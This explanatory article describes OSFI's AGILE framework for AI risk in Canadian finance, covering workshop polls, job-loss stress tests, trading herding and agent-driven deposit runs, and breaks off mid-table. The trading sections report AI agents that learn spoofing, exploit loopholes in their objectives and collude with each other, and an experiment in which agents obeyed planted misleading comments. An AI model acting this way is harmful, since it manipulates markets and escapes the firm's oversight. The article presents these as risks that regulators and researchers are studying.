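# The AGILE framework for managing AI risks in Canadian finance

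## The regulator, the forum and the report

AGILE is a voluntary framework for managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in Canadian banks, insurers and other financial firms. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), the federal regulator of banks and insurers, published it on 23 March 2026 with the Global Risk Institute (GRI), a Toronto research body on financial risk. It forms the core of OSFI's *FIFAI II: AI Risks and Opportunities*, the final report on four workshops held between May and November 2025. FIFAI is the Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence, and "II" marks its second phase. Much of the coverage came in April, including *Adopting AI in financial services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Fasken.

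AGILE stands for Awareness, Guardrails, Innovation, Learning and Ecosystem Resiliency. Awareness means that boards and executives track how AI changes their risks and run stress tests (calculations of losses under a severe but plausible scenario) that take AI into account. Guardrails are a firm's internal controls, including data standards, checks on suppliers, human oversight of high-impact decisions and clear disclosure to consumers. Innovation means adopting AI boldly, on the view that firms need it to compete and to defend themselves. Learning covers training for staff, managers and directors, and AI literacy for consumers. Ecosystem Resiliency covers work no firm can do alone, such as setting common standards for shared suppliers, securing digital identity and planning for incidents that hit many firms at once.

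The final report has 25 headings and about ninety recommended actions under these five parts. The actions are not binding, and none has a numerical threshold or a deadline.

### The sponsoring bodies

OSFI is an independent agency of the federal government. It supervises more than 400 financial institutions, including every bank in Canada, and 1,200 private pension plans, according to its *What we do*. Its mandate is to protect depositors, policyholders and other creditors. According to *Chapter 1* of an OSFI annual report, it must also have due regard for the need of institutions to compete and take reasonable risks. A framework that includes both Innovation and Guardrails suits this mandate.

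GRI is a non-profit partnership that had 45 public and private members when OSFI announced the forum's first report in a news release, *Artificial Intelligence in Finance requires specific safeguards*. The members come from government and from asset management, banking, credit unions, insurance and pensions, so many of them belong to the industries that AGILE addresses.

Four other federal bodies each co-hosted at least one workshop. The Department of Finance prepares financial legislation and budget measures. The Bank of Canada, the central bank, monitors the stability of the whole financial system. The Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre of Canada (FINTRAC) traces criminal money through the financial system, and police use its findings to open investigations and obtain warrants. FINTRAC (2026) counted over 8,600 subjects of interest in the previous year's work. The Financial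 Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC) checks that federally regulated firms obey consumer protection law, and its *Annual report 2024 to 2025* also lists financial literacy among its tasks. FCAC's deputy commissioner, Manon Bombardier, told members of Parliament that the Department of Finance puts new protections in place and FCAC supervises compliance (openparliament.ca).

Even together, these bodies do not govern all of Canadian finance. In the final report, OSFI and its partners count 14 jurisdictions involved in financial regulation: the federal government, ten provinces and three territories. Most credit unions and securities dealers answer to provincial authorities. AGILE also includes recommendations for these firms and for governments, so OSFI could not impose much of the framework.

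### Guidelines, bulletins and the standing of the report

OSFI sets out what it expects of institutions in guidelines, four of which bear most directly on AI. B-10 covers third parties, the firms that supply an institution, such as a cloud host or the developer of a language model. B-13 covers technology and cyber risk, and E-21 covers operational resilience, an institution's ability to keep critical services running through a disruption. E-23 takes effect in May 2027 and covers model risk, which OSFI's *Backgrounder* defines as the potential for adverse outcomes from the design, development, implementation or use of models, including AI.

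A third party has its own suppliers, and those suppliers have others. The firms further down the chain are usually called nth parties. An institution has no contract with them and often does not know who they are, but a failure at any of them can affect the institution.

A guideline is weaker than a law. OSFI's *Guidelines and regulatory notices* describes guidelines as "not legally binding" but says institutions must expect to follow them. Supervisors use guidelines to judge whether an institution manages its risks properly, and an institution that ignores one may face closer scrutiny. Laws and guidelines often work together. In 2023, Bill C-47 required OSFI to supervise whether institutions have adequate policies against threats to their integrity and security, including foreign interference. OSFI then wrote a guideline explaining what it would look for, as Mondaq's *Final OSFI integrity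 and security guideline released* recounts. For urgent matters, OSFI can also issue a regulatory notice, a temporary document that sets expectations without the usual consultation.

An OSFI bulletin is a short notice that suggests sound practices under existing guidelines and adds no new expectations. OSFI issued two on AI in the months after the final report. In the April bulletin, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OSFI uses "we expect" for principles already in B-13 and E-21, and "can consider" for new suggestions. The July bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), follows the same pattern. Readers do not always keep this distinction. *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector*, by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, presented the July bulletin as "new guidance", which is understandable because the supervisor who suggests a practice in a bulletin will later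 examine the institution under the guideline that the bulletin cites.

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models available at a given time, so the set changes with every major release. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence* defines the term similarly. OSFI's example in April was Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic that can find software flaws, chain them together and write attacks that exploit them at machine speed.

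Agentic AI is harder to define. The final report's glossary defines it as "AI systems capable of autonomously initiating actions or decisions", which, read literally, would include an ordinary fraud filter that blocks a card payment. A narrower definition appears in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, which Canada issued with Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It describes systems of agents that rely on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to reason, plan and act without human intervention. This definition is more useful for finance. Under it, an AI agent pursues a goal through several steps and takes actions along the way, such as moving money, with little or no human approval.

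A forum report ranks below even a bulletin. The final report opens with a disclaimer that its content reflects the views of individual speakers and participants, and that readers should not take it as current or future guidance from OSFI, FCAC, FINTRAC, the Department of Finance, the Bank of Canada or any other regulator. A bank that ignored AGILE would breach nothing if it met the guidelines by other means. Both 2026 bulletins still list the first workshop's report among their related links. *Canada’s banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks* (Chouiekh, 2026) reports that by October OSFI was considering minimum standards.

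### From EDGE to AGILE

The forum began in 2022, when OSFI and GRI brought together people from industry, government and universities to discuss the responsible use of AI in finance. Four workshops led to a 2023 report, *A Canadian Perspective on Responsible AI*, and to four principles under the acronym EDGE: Explainability, Data, Governance and Ethics. Explainability means that customers and other stakeholders can understand how a model reaches its conclusions. Governance means having a framework of responsibility and accountability for AI within the firm. Ethics means considering the broader effects of AI on society. For the data principle, OSFI and GRI described in the news release what data lets institutions do, from tailoring products to detecting fraud, but named no standard for the data to meet.

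In December 2023 OSFI and FCAC sent federally regulated institutions a voluntary questionnaire about AI and quantum computing. According to the risk report they published on 24 September 2024, about 30% of institutions used AI in 2019 and 50% in 2023, and 70% were expected to by 2026. These figures include any use at all, so a small insurer with one tool for summarising documents counts the same as a bank that approves credit by machine learning. Institutions that used AI may also have been more likely to respond. Still, a rise this large is probably real, especially since institutions also reported that they had expanded their use of AI into pricing, underwriting, claims, trading and credit decisions.

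In the 2024 report, OSFI and FCAC also wrote that the EDGE principles had been well received but "may not have sufficiently addressed difficult practical challenges and trade-offs". One trade-off they described is between detecting bias and protecting privacy. To find out whether a lending model disadvantages people of a certain race or religion, a bank needs to know its customers' race or religion, but collecting that information creates a privacy risk. Principles that favour ethics and good data do not settle whether the bank should collect it. OSFI planned a second forum to establish "more specific best practices".

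By the time that forum reported, its sponsors gave a different reason for moving on from EDGE. They said EDGE dealt with risks that arise inside an institution when it develops, deploys and uses AI, and that the risks had outgrown this scope because institutions were adopting AI quickly, the technology had advanced, and AI was changing the environment outside the firm. The argument is sound, though limited. A credit union that uses no AI can lose money to a caller with a cloned voice, or stop work because a supplier's AI service has failed, and explainable models would not help with either problem. In 2024, OSFI and FCAC had already listed as a pitfall the belief that a firm without AI has no AI risks.

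The complaint in 2024, however, was about depth rather than breadth, and AGILE addresses it only in part. For instance, the final report recommends that contracts with critical suppliers require bias testing for consumer-facing AI, but it does not cover where the sensitive data for that testing would come from. AGILE builds on EDGE, which remains in place and which the sponsors call the foundation for responsible adoption.

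The final report states that Canadian institutions "have generally aligned with EDGE principles" and gives two reasons. The first is that participants thought so, but many of them worked for those institutions, so this is largely a self-assessment. The second is a ranking by Evident Insights, a firm that benchmarks the use of AI in banking and insurance. In 2025 it placed Canada's five largest banks and two Canadian insurers among the top 15 in the world for "transparency of responsible AI activities".

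Transparency of this kind concerns what a firm discloses, which may differ from what it does. A bank could publish an excellent policy on explainable lending and apply it badly, or a smaller one could run careful controls and publish nothing. The ranking also credits only seven of the more than 400 firms that OSFI supervises. The five banks among them do most of the country's banking, but the seven are also the firms with the most money and staff to spend on AI governance. OSFI had earlier found, through its questionnaire, "a wide range of practices for risk management and governance". The ranking suggests that the largest institutions are open about their AI policies by world standards. Nobody has shown whether the sector as a whole follows EDGE, and principles this general would be hard to audit.

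### The workshops and their polls

Each of the four workshops had its own subject and its own hosts, with GRI the only constant.

| Subject | Date in 2025 | Hosts with GRI | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and cybersecurity | 28 May | OSFI, Department of Finance | 56 |
| Financial crime | 1 October | FINTRAC | more than 60 |
| Financial stability | 29 October | OSFI, Department of Finance, Bank of Canada | over 50 |
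| Financial well-being and consumer protection | 13 November | FCAC | more than 55 |

The attendance figures come from the hosts, in OSFI's *FIFAI II* interim reports on security and financial stability and Global Risk Institute's *FIFAI II* pages on financial crime and consumer protection. They add up to more than 220, but FCAC's *Final report from the second Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a total of more than 170 people. The most likely explanation is that some people attended more than once.

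The first workshop's participants were banks, insurers, credit unions, asset managers, technology providers, academics and officials. The hosts' descriptions mention consumer organisations only for the last workshop. FCAC's *Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence workshop* (2025) lists consumer advocacy groups there alongside the largest banks, technology companies and law firms. Participants in the other three workshops therefore probably heard little from people who represent bank customers when they discussed fraud, suppliers or market crashes.

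An interim report followed each workshop, the first in July 2025 and the other three in November and December. The reports summarise the discussion, list measures participants suggested, and in several cases give the results of polls of those present. The poll percentages have been quoted more widely than the discussion, and they need to be interpreted with some care.

At the workshop on financial stability, participants could choose up to two "significant contributors to systemic risk", and 44% chose autonomous AI that influences markets. Dependence on the same few third parties came second with 32%. The five results for the question (44%, 32%, 30%, 28% and 22%) all correspond to whole numbers of people if exactly 50 people answered, in which case the top two options were only six people apart, with 22 and 16. In the text beside the chart, OSFI and its co-hosts wrote that 44% saw autonomous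 systems as the "primary source" of AI-related systemic risk. The question cannot support this, because participants could choose two options but not rank them, and 56% did not choose autonomous AI at all.

If the 50 participants had been a random sample from a large population of experts, the usual 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 50), which is about 0.14, or 14 percentage points. The share in the wider population could then plausibly lie anywhere between 30% and 58%. The actual uncertainty is greater, because the hosts invited the participants and the formula does not account for the views of people who were never asked.

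The results for another question at the same workshop have a smaller problem. According to a note, the percentages exceed 100 because participants could choose two answers, but they add up to exactly 100. Readers cannot tell whether they are shares of people or shares of votes.

Press coverage can also change the meaning of a poll. At the workshop on financial crime, 89% of participants saw fraud as the crime that AI was most likely to increase, against 9% for money laundering and 2% for insider threats, according to Investment Executive's *Fraudsters seen as ‘ten steps ahead’*. With about 60 people in the room, that 2% must have been a single person. Participants were asked to compare crimes, but O’Donoghue (2025) reported the result under the headline *89% of experts warn that AI will cause a surge in fraud*, which turned it into a forecast by experts in general.

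The polls are still a reasonable basis for choosing what to investigate. They record what worried 50 or 60 well-placed people on a given day, and people who run fraud teams or trading desks may notice a problem before it appears in any statistics. But the polls cannot establish how likely a risk is, how much it would cost, or whether a proposed remedy works. The final report omits them and gives no count of how many participants supported any of its ninety or so actions, so any evidence for those actions has to come from elsewhere.

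The sponsors sorted AGILE's actions into immediate priorities and priorities for the "short to medium term", and each list has one entry for each of the framework's five parts. The immediate priorities are for boards and executives to learn about AI risks and prepare for AI agents, institutions to return to basics such as cyber hygiene and checks on suppliers, firms to experiment with AI under safeguards, the industry to set up training, and regulators to begin clarifying how existing rules apply to AI. The later priorities are stress tests with AI scenarios, adaptable controls and clearer disclosure to consumers, the replacement of old computer systems, partnerships with universities, and a legal and privacy framework for sharing information about threats.

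Neither list has dates. The order seems to depend more on how easy the tasks are than on how serious the dangers are. An institution can brief its board next month, but firms that want to exchange data about suspected attackers must first settle what privacy law allows. Of the immediate tasks, clarifying the existing rules was most clearly OSFI's responsibility. OSFI started within weeks, when the April bulletin tied its advice on frontier AI to numbered principles in B-10, B-13 and E-21.

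## Awareness: board oversight and stress tests for AI-driven job losses

Half of the Awareness part covers who looks for new risks, where they record them and when the board hears about them. The rest covers particular risks from outside the firm, including the possibility that borrowers lose their jobs because of AI.

### From a horizon scan to a board decision

The procedural actions that OSFI and its partners list separately work best as a sequence. Staff scan for new technology, assess what it could do to the firm, and enter it in the emerging risk inventory, a list of risks not yet part of day-to-day risk management. The firm also sets triggers for "revisiting governance assumptions" as a technology moves from concept to reality. When a trigger is met, the executive in charge of AI takes the matter to the board, which decides whether to change the firm's strategy, limits or controls.

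A bank might have approved a chatbot in 2024 to answer its employees' questions about mortgage policy, and its risk committee might have rated the tool low risk because an employee read every answer before acting on it. If the supplier offers an upgrade two years later that lets the tool change a customer's payment date by itself, the reason for the low rating no longer applies, so a trigger should send the rating back to the committee. Without a trigger, the upgrade could go through as routine software maintenance.

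The final report gives no example of a trigger. "From concept to reality" is too vague to be one, because nobody can say which day agentic AI became real. A usable trigger needs an observable event, a threshold, a decision to reopen and a deadline. The following three triggers are invented examples for a mid-sized bank.

| Event | Threshold | Decision to reopen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI tool gains the ability to act | Any action that changes a customer's account | The tool's risk rating | Before the feature goes live |
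| A supplier replaces the model behind an approved tool | Errors on the bank's own test questions rise by a fifth | Approval to use the tool | 10 working days |
| Employers in one industry deposit less pay into customers' accounts | A fall 5 percentage points larger than in other industries over three months | The lending limit for that industry | Next credit committee meeting |

If the thresholds are too low, committees will spend their time repeatedly approving the same tools, and people will start to ignore the alerts. A bank could reduce this problem by testing each trigger on its records from the past few years to see how often it would have fired.

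OSFI and its partners also recommend executive oversight of AI "if not already in place", but they don't specify which executive should be responsible. A head of technology whose bonus depends on rolling out AI is an awkward choice. A single AI executive may also overlook the risk from job losses caused by AI at other companies. Those losses would affect a bank through its loans, even if the bank used no AI itself, and the head of credit risk is usually responsible for those loans. Unless the board assigns this risk to a named person, each executive may assume that the other is managing it.

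The procedural half of Awareness overlaps with what OSFI examines anyway. In its Annual Risk Outlook for 2026–27, OSFI plans to assess how well the boards of banks and insurers oversee risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk a firm is willing to take. It also plans to monitor the oversight of AI at selected insurers. Dated triggers and minutes of the decisions that followed would give a supervisor much stronger evidence of oversight than an inventory alone, because a firm can list a risk and do nothing about it.

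### How job losses reach a lender

In the poll on systemic risk at the financial stability workshop, 28% of participants chose AI-driven shocks to the real economy, the fourth most common choice of five. OSFI and its co-hosts report that some participants saw job losses and the resulting bad loans as the main way AI could cause a systemic shock.

AI can lead to losses at a bank in several steps. A worker loses her job because AI replaces her or takes customers away from her employer. She lives on severance pay, savings and employment insurance, then on credit cards, and eventually misses payments. The lender loses money only if it recovers less than she owes, for example because her home sells for less than the mortgage. The process can stop at any step. A worker who finds a similar job within three months will probably never default, and a homeowner with plenty of equity can sell the house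 and repay the loan in full.

In Canada, some of these protections are weaker than they were. The Bank of Canada (2026) warned in May that the most indebted households have "very little financial flexibility to cope with a job loss". By then, home prices had fallen 20% from their 2022 peak, which leaves recent buyers with less equity. Bank staff estimated in the *Financial Stability Report 2026* that 4% of borrowers renewing a mortgage in 2027 would be unable to refinance, with the share at about 9% in the Toronto area. If prices fell by another 10%, those shares would rise to 7% and 12%. Toronto is also the centre of Canadian finance, so layoffs among its office workers would affect a housing market where refinancing is already hardest.

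Workshop participants thought the outcome might be a "K-shaped" economy, in which some people and firms prosper while others decline. This is bad for lenders even if the economy grows overall, because a borrower whose income doubles still pays only the agreed interest, while one who loses her income may not repay at all. Suppose a bank earns $2,000 a year, or 2%, on each $100,000 loan after paying for its own funding. If one borrower defaults and the bank recovers 60% of the loan, it loses $40,000, as much as it earns in a year on twenty good loans. Prosperous customers may also borrow more or buy investment products, which would benefit a large bank more than a small lender that mostly makes mortgages.

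### The effect on one loan book

Lenders estimate losses with a standard formula:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure

Probability of default is the share of borrowers expected to stop paying within a year. Loss given default is the share of the debt that the lender fails to recover, and exposure is the amount owed. The table below gives an invented example in which a bank has lent $10 billion, including $2 billion to workers and firms in one industry that AI can largely automate.

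| Scenario | Exposed industry ($2 billion) | All other loans ($8 billion) | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 1% × 30% = $6 million | 1% × 30% = $24 million | $30 million (0.30% of loans) |
| K-shaped shock | 6% × 40% = $48 million | 0.8% × 30% = $19.2 million | $67.2 million (0.67%) |
| Shock that spreads | 6% × 40% = $48 million | 1.5% × 40% = $48 million | $96 million (0.96%) |

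In the K-shaped case, other borrowers do better and default less often, which saves the bank $4.8 million, but losses in the exposed industry rise by $42 million. Even if none of the other borrowers defaulted, the bank would save only $24 million, so expected losses would still go up. In the third row's scenario, laid-off workers spend less and home prices fall generally, so defaults and losses rise across the whole book.

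The two percentages tend to get worse together because the layoffs that cause defaults also lower the prices of the homes and business assets that secure the loans. Exposure, which the table holds constant, would probably rise too, because borrowers in trouble draw on their credit lines before they miss a payment.

A bank's existing models could miss much of this. They estimate the probability of default from data on past borrowers, and in past recessions borrowers with salaried office jobs were usually safer. If AI mainly replaces office workers, the models will give low default probabilities to the people whose risk has risen. The workshop participants therefore thought lenders might need to recalibrate their credit assessments and the risk factors they use.

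### Which warning signs would come first

The final report recommends that firms "identify and monitor early warning metrics" for credit risk but names none for job losses. In the invented bank, the default rate would be among the last figures to change. Job advertisements in the exposed industry would probably fall first, since employers can stop hiring sooner than they can dismiss people. The bank would then see smaller or fewer pay deposits, followed by higher credit card balances and more customers making only the minimum payment. Missed card payments would come next, and missed mortgage payments later, because people try hard to keep their homes.

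For companies, market prices can move before any of this. In its May report, the Bank of Canada described how fears about AI drove down the shares of some software companies and substantially widened the spreads on leveraged loans to the sector. (A spread is the extra interest investors demand for risk, and leveraged loans are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt.) Investors also withdrew money from private credit funds that lend to software firms. A bank could use early signals like these, though investors can be wrong, and a wider spread means they expect more defaults, not that more have occurred.

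Arrears are harder to interpret because Canadian borrowers are already under pressure for other reasons. The last five-year fixed-payment mortgages from the pandemic, about 12% of outstanding mortgages, come up for renewal in the year from May 2026. The Bank of Canada expects their payments to rise by about 15% on average. OSFI expects more arrears and defaults over two years, partly because of mortgage renewals and trade. Global News reported in *BMO and Scotiabank eye mortgage ‘pressure,’ AI risks in earnings* that both banks highlighted mortgage customers under additional pressure in December 2026. A bank that watched only its total arrears could easily mistake the effects of expensive renewals for those of AI, or the reverse. Comparing borrowers in exposed occupations with similar borrowers elsewhere, as the third trigger above does with pay deposits, would separate the two better.

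Another idea from the workshop was for industry and government to share more data so that job losses could be linked with credit risk. A bank can see that a customer's pay has stopped, but not whether she has retired, moved her account or lost her job. Government records show who claims employment insurance, but not who has a large mortgage. Even anonymous counts of claims by industry and region would help a lender check the signs of job loss in its own data. The counts would not show whether AI was the cause, however, and smaller lenders would still need enough customers in an industry to detect a pattern.

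In the final report, OSFI and its partners kept the recommendations on stress tests and early warnings but left out this one. The report's proposals on information sharing concern cyberattacks, fraud and similar incidents.

### How many jobs are at stake

OSFI and its partners support the final report's warning about jobs with two figures from 2024. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that AI automation will affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies. According to research by the bank Citi, 54% of finance jobs face potential displacement by AI, the highest share of any major industry.

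Neither figure forecasts unemployment. The IMF's 60% refers to jobs exposed to AI, and an exposed accountant might lose her job or might keep it and get more done. Citi's 54% is closer to job loss, but it measures potential and doesn't predict how many employers will use the technology this way or when. Almost 850,000 people work in Canadian finance. If Citi's estimate applied equally to Canada, which is a large assumption, 54% would be about 460,000 jobs. In the final report, OSFI and its partners also cite a projection that AI could create an average of 41,500 new jobs a year in the decade to 2035, but they do not reconcile it with the other two figures.

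A lender would have to make several more assumptions to use such numbers. Suppose that 60% of borrowers have exposed jobs, one in ten of these lose them within three years, and two-thirds of those find work before their savings run out. That leaves 2% of borrowers at risk of default. If one in four exposed workers lost their jobs instead, the share at risk would be 5%. These rates are invented, but the result depends heavily on them, and a bank can't tell from the 60% alone which rates to use.

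Canadian evidence does not yet show a wave of AI layoffs. According to MPA's *AI is coming for Canadian jobs*, Michelle Alexopoulos, an external deputy governor of the Bank of Canada, said AI is already being used in the economy but has not brought the disruption many feared. The unemployment rate stayed between about 6.5% and 7% in the year to May 2026, and OSFI linked the soft labour market to trade in particular. National averages could still hide losses in a few occupations. They also miss one way AI could affect lenders without layoffs. If employers hire fewer graduates, most of those affected will have no mortgage to default on, and banks will notice only that fewer young people apply for one.

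Workshop participants also suggested exploring incentives for financial firms to redeploy employees whose jobs AI takes over. The economic case is reasonable, because a bank that retrains a hundred clerks pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to other lenders, landlords and shops that would otherwise have lost those clerks' payments. Nobody specified what the incentive would be or who would fund it, and paying firms to keep people could delay the productivity gains that AGILE also promotes. The final report omits the idea and recommends that firms manage "workforce transitions" with economic growth as the primary objective.

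### Whether anyone has run the test

No regulator appears to have published a stress test in which AI causes mass job losses. The nearest Canadian equivalent is the Bank of Canada's May 2026 scenario, which combines three years of oil at about US$100 a barrel with severe stress in financial markets. Unemployment rises to around 10% and home prices fall by about 25%. Credit losses at the major banks reach slightly more than 1% of loans, which is worse than in the 2008–09 crisis but not enough to reduce their regulatory capital.

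This result offers some reassurance about AI too, since a lender loses the same amount whatever caused the borrower's job loss. But the two shocks could develop differently. In the oil scenario, high inflation keeps interest rates up, while an AI shock might lower prices and allow the central bank to cut rates, which would help borrowers. On the other hand, many workers laid off in a recession find similar jobs when it ends, and people displaced by AI might not. They may also be better paid, with larger mortgages. The Bank of Canada's result is therefore not enough to determine how the banks would cope with job losses from AI.

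The US Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test also used a general recession. Wolak (2026) reported in *Fed annual stress test finds banks resilient in severe recession scenario* that all 32 banks stayed above their minimum capital after $708 billion in modelled losses. A more targeted scenario could focus on occupations exposed to AI, much as a 2023 Federal Reserve scenario focused on downtown office property, which had lost tenants to remote work.

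Britain has come closest to doing so. A parliamentary committee found that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority ran no AI-specific cyber or market stress tests and called on them to start, according to QA Financial's *Standard Chartered legal head flags urgent push for AI stress testing*. In March 2026 the Bank of England was planning to simulate an AI shock with heavy job losses and to consider adding it to its bank stress tests to capture a surge in loan defaults, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg Law's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026).

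The Bank of England's later plans have focused on other AI risks. By October, it was considering AI turmoil as one option for its next exercise covering the whole financial system but had not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The exercise then under way already included AI, but in a scenario where AI companies lose value and the technology's development stalls. That is almost the opposite of mass displacement, which requires AI to work well enough for employers to replace people with it. In November, the Bank confirmed that its 2027 test of operational resilience will cover frontier AI as a source of cyberattacks and disrupted services (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026).

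OSFI's priorities in 2026 were similar. In its Annual Risk Outlook, published soon after the final report, OSFI commits to studying what AI means for model, cyber, fraud, money laundering and third-party risk, but does not list credit risk. The outlook treats weaker employment as a danger to mortgages, but attributes it to geopolitics, trade and commodity prices. In October OSFI (2026) released an update focused on frontier AI, which emphasised cyber, technology, third-party and reputational risks, according to The Canadian Press' *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (2026).

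Individual banks may have run AI job-loss scenarios without publishing them. Banks assess their own capital needs, and OSFI reviews a selection of these assessments, so OSFI could ask for such a scenario in a future round without writing a new guideline. If every bank designed its own scenario, nobody could compare the results or add them up. OSFI would have to set common assumptions about which occupations lose work, how quickly and for how long, which the IMF and Citi figures do not provide.

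## Awareness: trading models and AI agents that move money

AI systems that trade securities or move cash could do damage within minutes, while job losses would take months or years to show up in a bank's accounts. Similar trading models may sell at the same time and deepen a fall in prices. AI agents that manage company cash or personal savings may react to the same news and pull money out of a bank or fund all at once.

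Participants at the workshop on 29 October 2025 took these dangers seriously. 44% named autonomous AI as a significant contributor to systemic risk, 32% named third-party concentration, 30% named interdependencies and feedback loops between AI systems, and 22% named dependence on AI with no "human in the loop". Someone worried about automated trading could reasonably have picked any of these except third-party concentration, and the other three options together drew about 60% of all choices.

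### How similar models deepen a fall

In a market with many independent traders, individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show what happens when the mistakes are related. They divide each AI trader's order into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder, which might come from a news story, a recent trend or a shortage of cash. If there are N traders, each remainder has variance σ², and the average correlation between them is ρ, then:

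variance of the average remainder = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. With 100 traders and no correlation, the variance falls to 1% of a single trader's. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 50.5%, about the same as with two independent traders.

Correlated orders do the most harm when a fall in price triggers more selling. Suppose each 1% fall leads trading models to sell enough to push the price down another 0.5%. An initial fall of 2% then becomes 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, or 4% in total. If each 1% fall instead causes another 0.8%, the total is 10%. These rates are invented, but the total rises steeply as more models respond in the same way. If each 1% fall causes another 1% or more, the price keeps falling until trading stops or buyers with a different view step in.

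None of this requires advanced AI. Ross and colleagues recount how trading algorithms that followed similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value in the Flash Crash of 2010. In the final report, OSFI and its partners identify shares and exchange-traded derivatives as possibly vulnerable areas. The Bank of Canada's *Overall assessment* (2026) adds that rising valuations have increased the risk of a sudden correction, though it does not attribute the higher valuations to AI.

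Some workshop participants were less worried, saying that existing controls and technical thresholds already make herding across the system less likely, and that Canadian institutions have built proprietary trading models that do not rely on third parties. Some also regarded volatility as a normal part of their business, which is reasonable because trading desks can profit from it. Their argument about proprietary models depends on whether separately built models behave differently, which researchers have begun to test.

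### What the herding experiments found

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2026) tested language models in a trading game that 32 financial professionals had played for a 2009 study. An asset starts at a price of 50 and turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees what earlier traders did and receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Herding means ignoring the hint to follow the crowd. Hansen and Lee simulated 32 AI agents and averaged the results across four models, two from Anthropic and one each from Meta and Amazon.

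The AI agents acted on their own hints 61% of the time, against 46% for the professionals. In a version where there might be no news and the asset might stay at 50, the AI agents did so 97% of the time and the professionals 51%. The AI agents never herded in either version, while the professionals herded in roughly 5% and 6% of decisions.

The agents avoided herding partly because they reasoned poorly. In one round of the version with uncertain news, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Given an unfavourable hint, one of the Anthropic models put the asset's expected value at 30 and decided to sell. It ignored the earlier trades. Accounting for them raised the expected value to 83, which made buying the better choice. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximising profit, herding rose from zero to 47% of decisions and the average payoff roughly quadrupled.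 A trading firm would probably give its agents similar guidance, so the original result may not apply to the agents that firms use.

The models also shared a bias about colour. When red stood for good news and green for bad, the share of decisions that followed the hint fell from 99% to 51%, and in a quarter of cases the agents bought on bad news and sold on good. A bias that several models learned from similar text could lead them all to trade in the wrong direction at the same time.

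Other experiments suggest that AI traders' behaviour depends on who else is in the market. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI traders mostly kept prices near fundamental value, and any bubbles were weaker than those among humans. But *Machine Spirits* (2026), which used markets of six agents over fifty periods, found that frontier models began to follow trends when they traded with trend followers, which are common in real markets.

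Ross and colleagues tested seven language models on 64 trading scenarios and found that the remainders of more capable models were more closely correlated. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This weakens the argument that buying from different suppliers would prevent herding. The evidence is modest, though, because all 21 pairs came from the same seven models.

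They then placed AI traders in a simulated market for a single asset. With accurate information, the AI traders brought the price closer to its true value than random traders did. The researchers next gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. In a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error reached five to seven times that of the random traders. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how readily they obey planted instructions. Still, a false story on a widely used news feed could reach many real agents in much the same way. On this evidence, agents that read the same misleading information are a greater worry than agents that copy one another.

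### Rogue traders and the problem of intent

Participants at the October workshop compared the risks of agentic AI to those of a rogue trader, an employee who makes large unauthorised bets and usually hides them. They suggested that similar controls should apply. Banks guard against rogue traders with position limits and with separate staff who confirm each trade. Both measures suit AI agents well, provided an agent cannot raise its own limit or approve its own transactions. The comparison works less well for scale, because a rogue trader is one person, while a flaw in an agent may be present in every copy that a bank and its competitors run.

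Some offences depend on what a trader intended, which makes them harder to apply to AI agents. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to create a false impression of demand. Investigators can look for that intention in a human trader's messages. But an agent told only to maximise profit might learn that placing and cancelling orders moves the price in its favour, even though nobody at the firm wanted it to manipulate the market.

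A keynote speaker at the workshop warned that AI systems may exploit loopholes in how their objectives are defined, and that relying on current rules about intent was not a responsible way to address this. Collusion raises the same problem. In the 2025 version of their paper, Hansen and Lee cite simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which trading algorithms that learn by trial and error coordinated their trades and earned more than they would have in a competitive market. If firms used such algorithms, an investigator looking for an agreement between the firms might find none.

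One alternative is to judge a firm by the effects of its system and the quality of its controls. That would make cases easier to prove, but it could punish firms for honest errors. The final report contains no action on intent-based rules, but it recommends that firms take accountability for everything their AI systems do.

### A deposit run in an hour

Companies keep large bank balances to pay staff and suppliers, and a treasurer usually decides where to keep the money. An AI agent doing this job could compare rates and read the news continuously. Workshop participants thought such agents might make corporate deposits less stable by responding more actively to posted rates, news and rumours on social media.

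The main rule on whether a bank can withstand withdrawals is the liquidity coverage ratio:

liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

High-quality liquid assets are cash and securities that a bank can sell easily, such as government bonds. The ratio should normally be at least 100%, so that the bank could survive for 30 days without new funding. The rule uses assumed outflows. For example, the international standard assumes that non-financial companies will withdraw 40% of their ordinary uninsured deposits.

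An invented bank has $20 billion in such deposits. Under the rule, the bank must assume that $8 billion of this leaves over 30 days, and it expects $4 billion in other net outflows. It holds $15 billion in liquid assets, so its ratio is 15 ÷ 12, or 125%. Then a false report spreads that the bank is insolvent. Within an hour, AI agents withdraw 80% of the money they manage, while no one else withdraws anything.

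| Share of corporate deposits run by agents | Outflow in one hour | As a share of the 30-day corporate outflow | Liquid assets left | Ratio after the hour |
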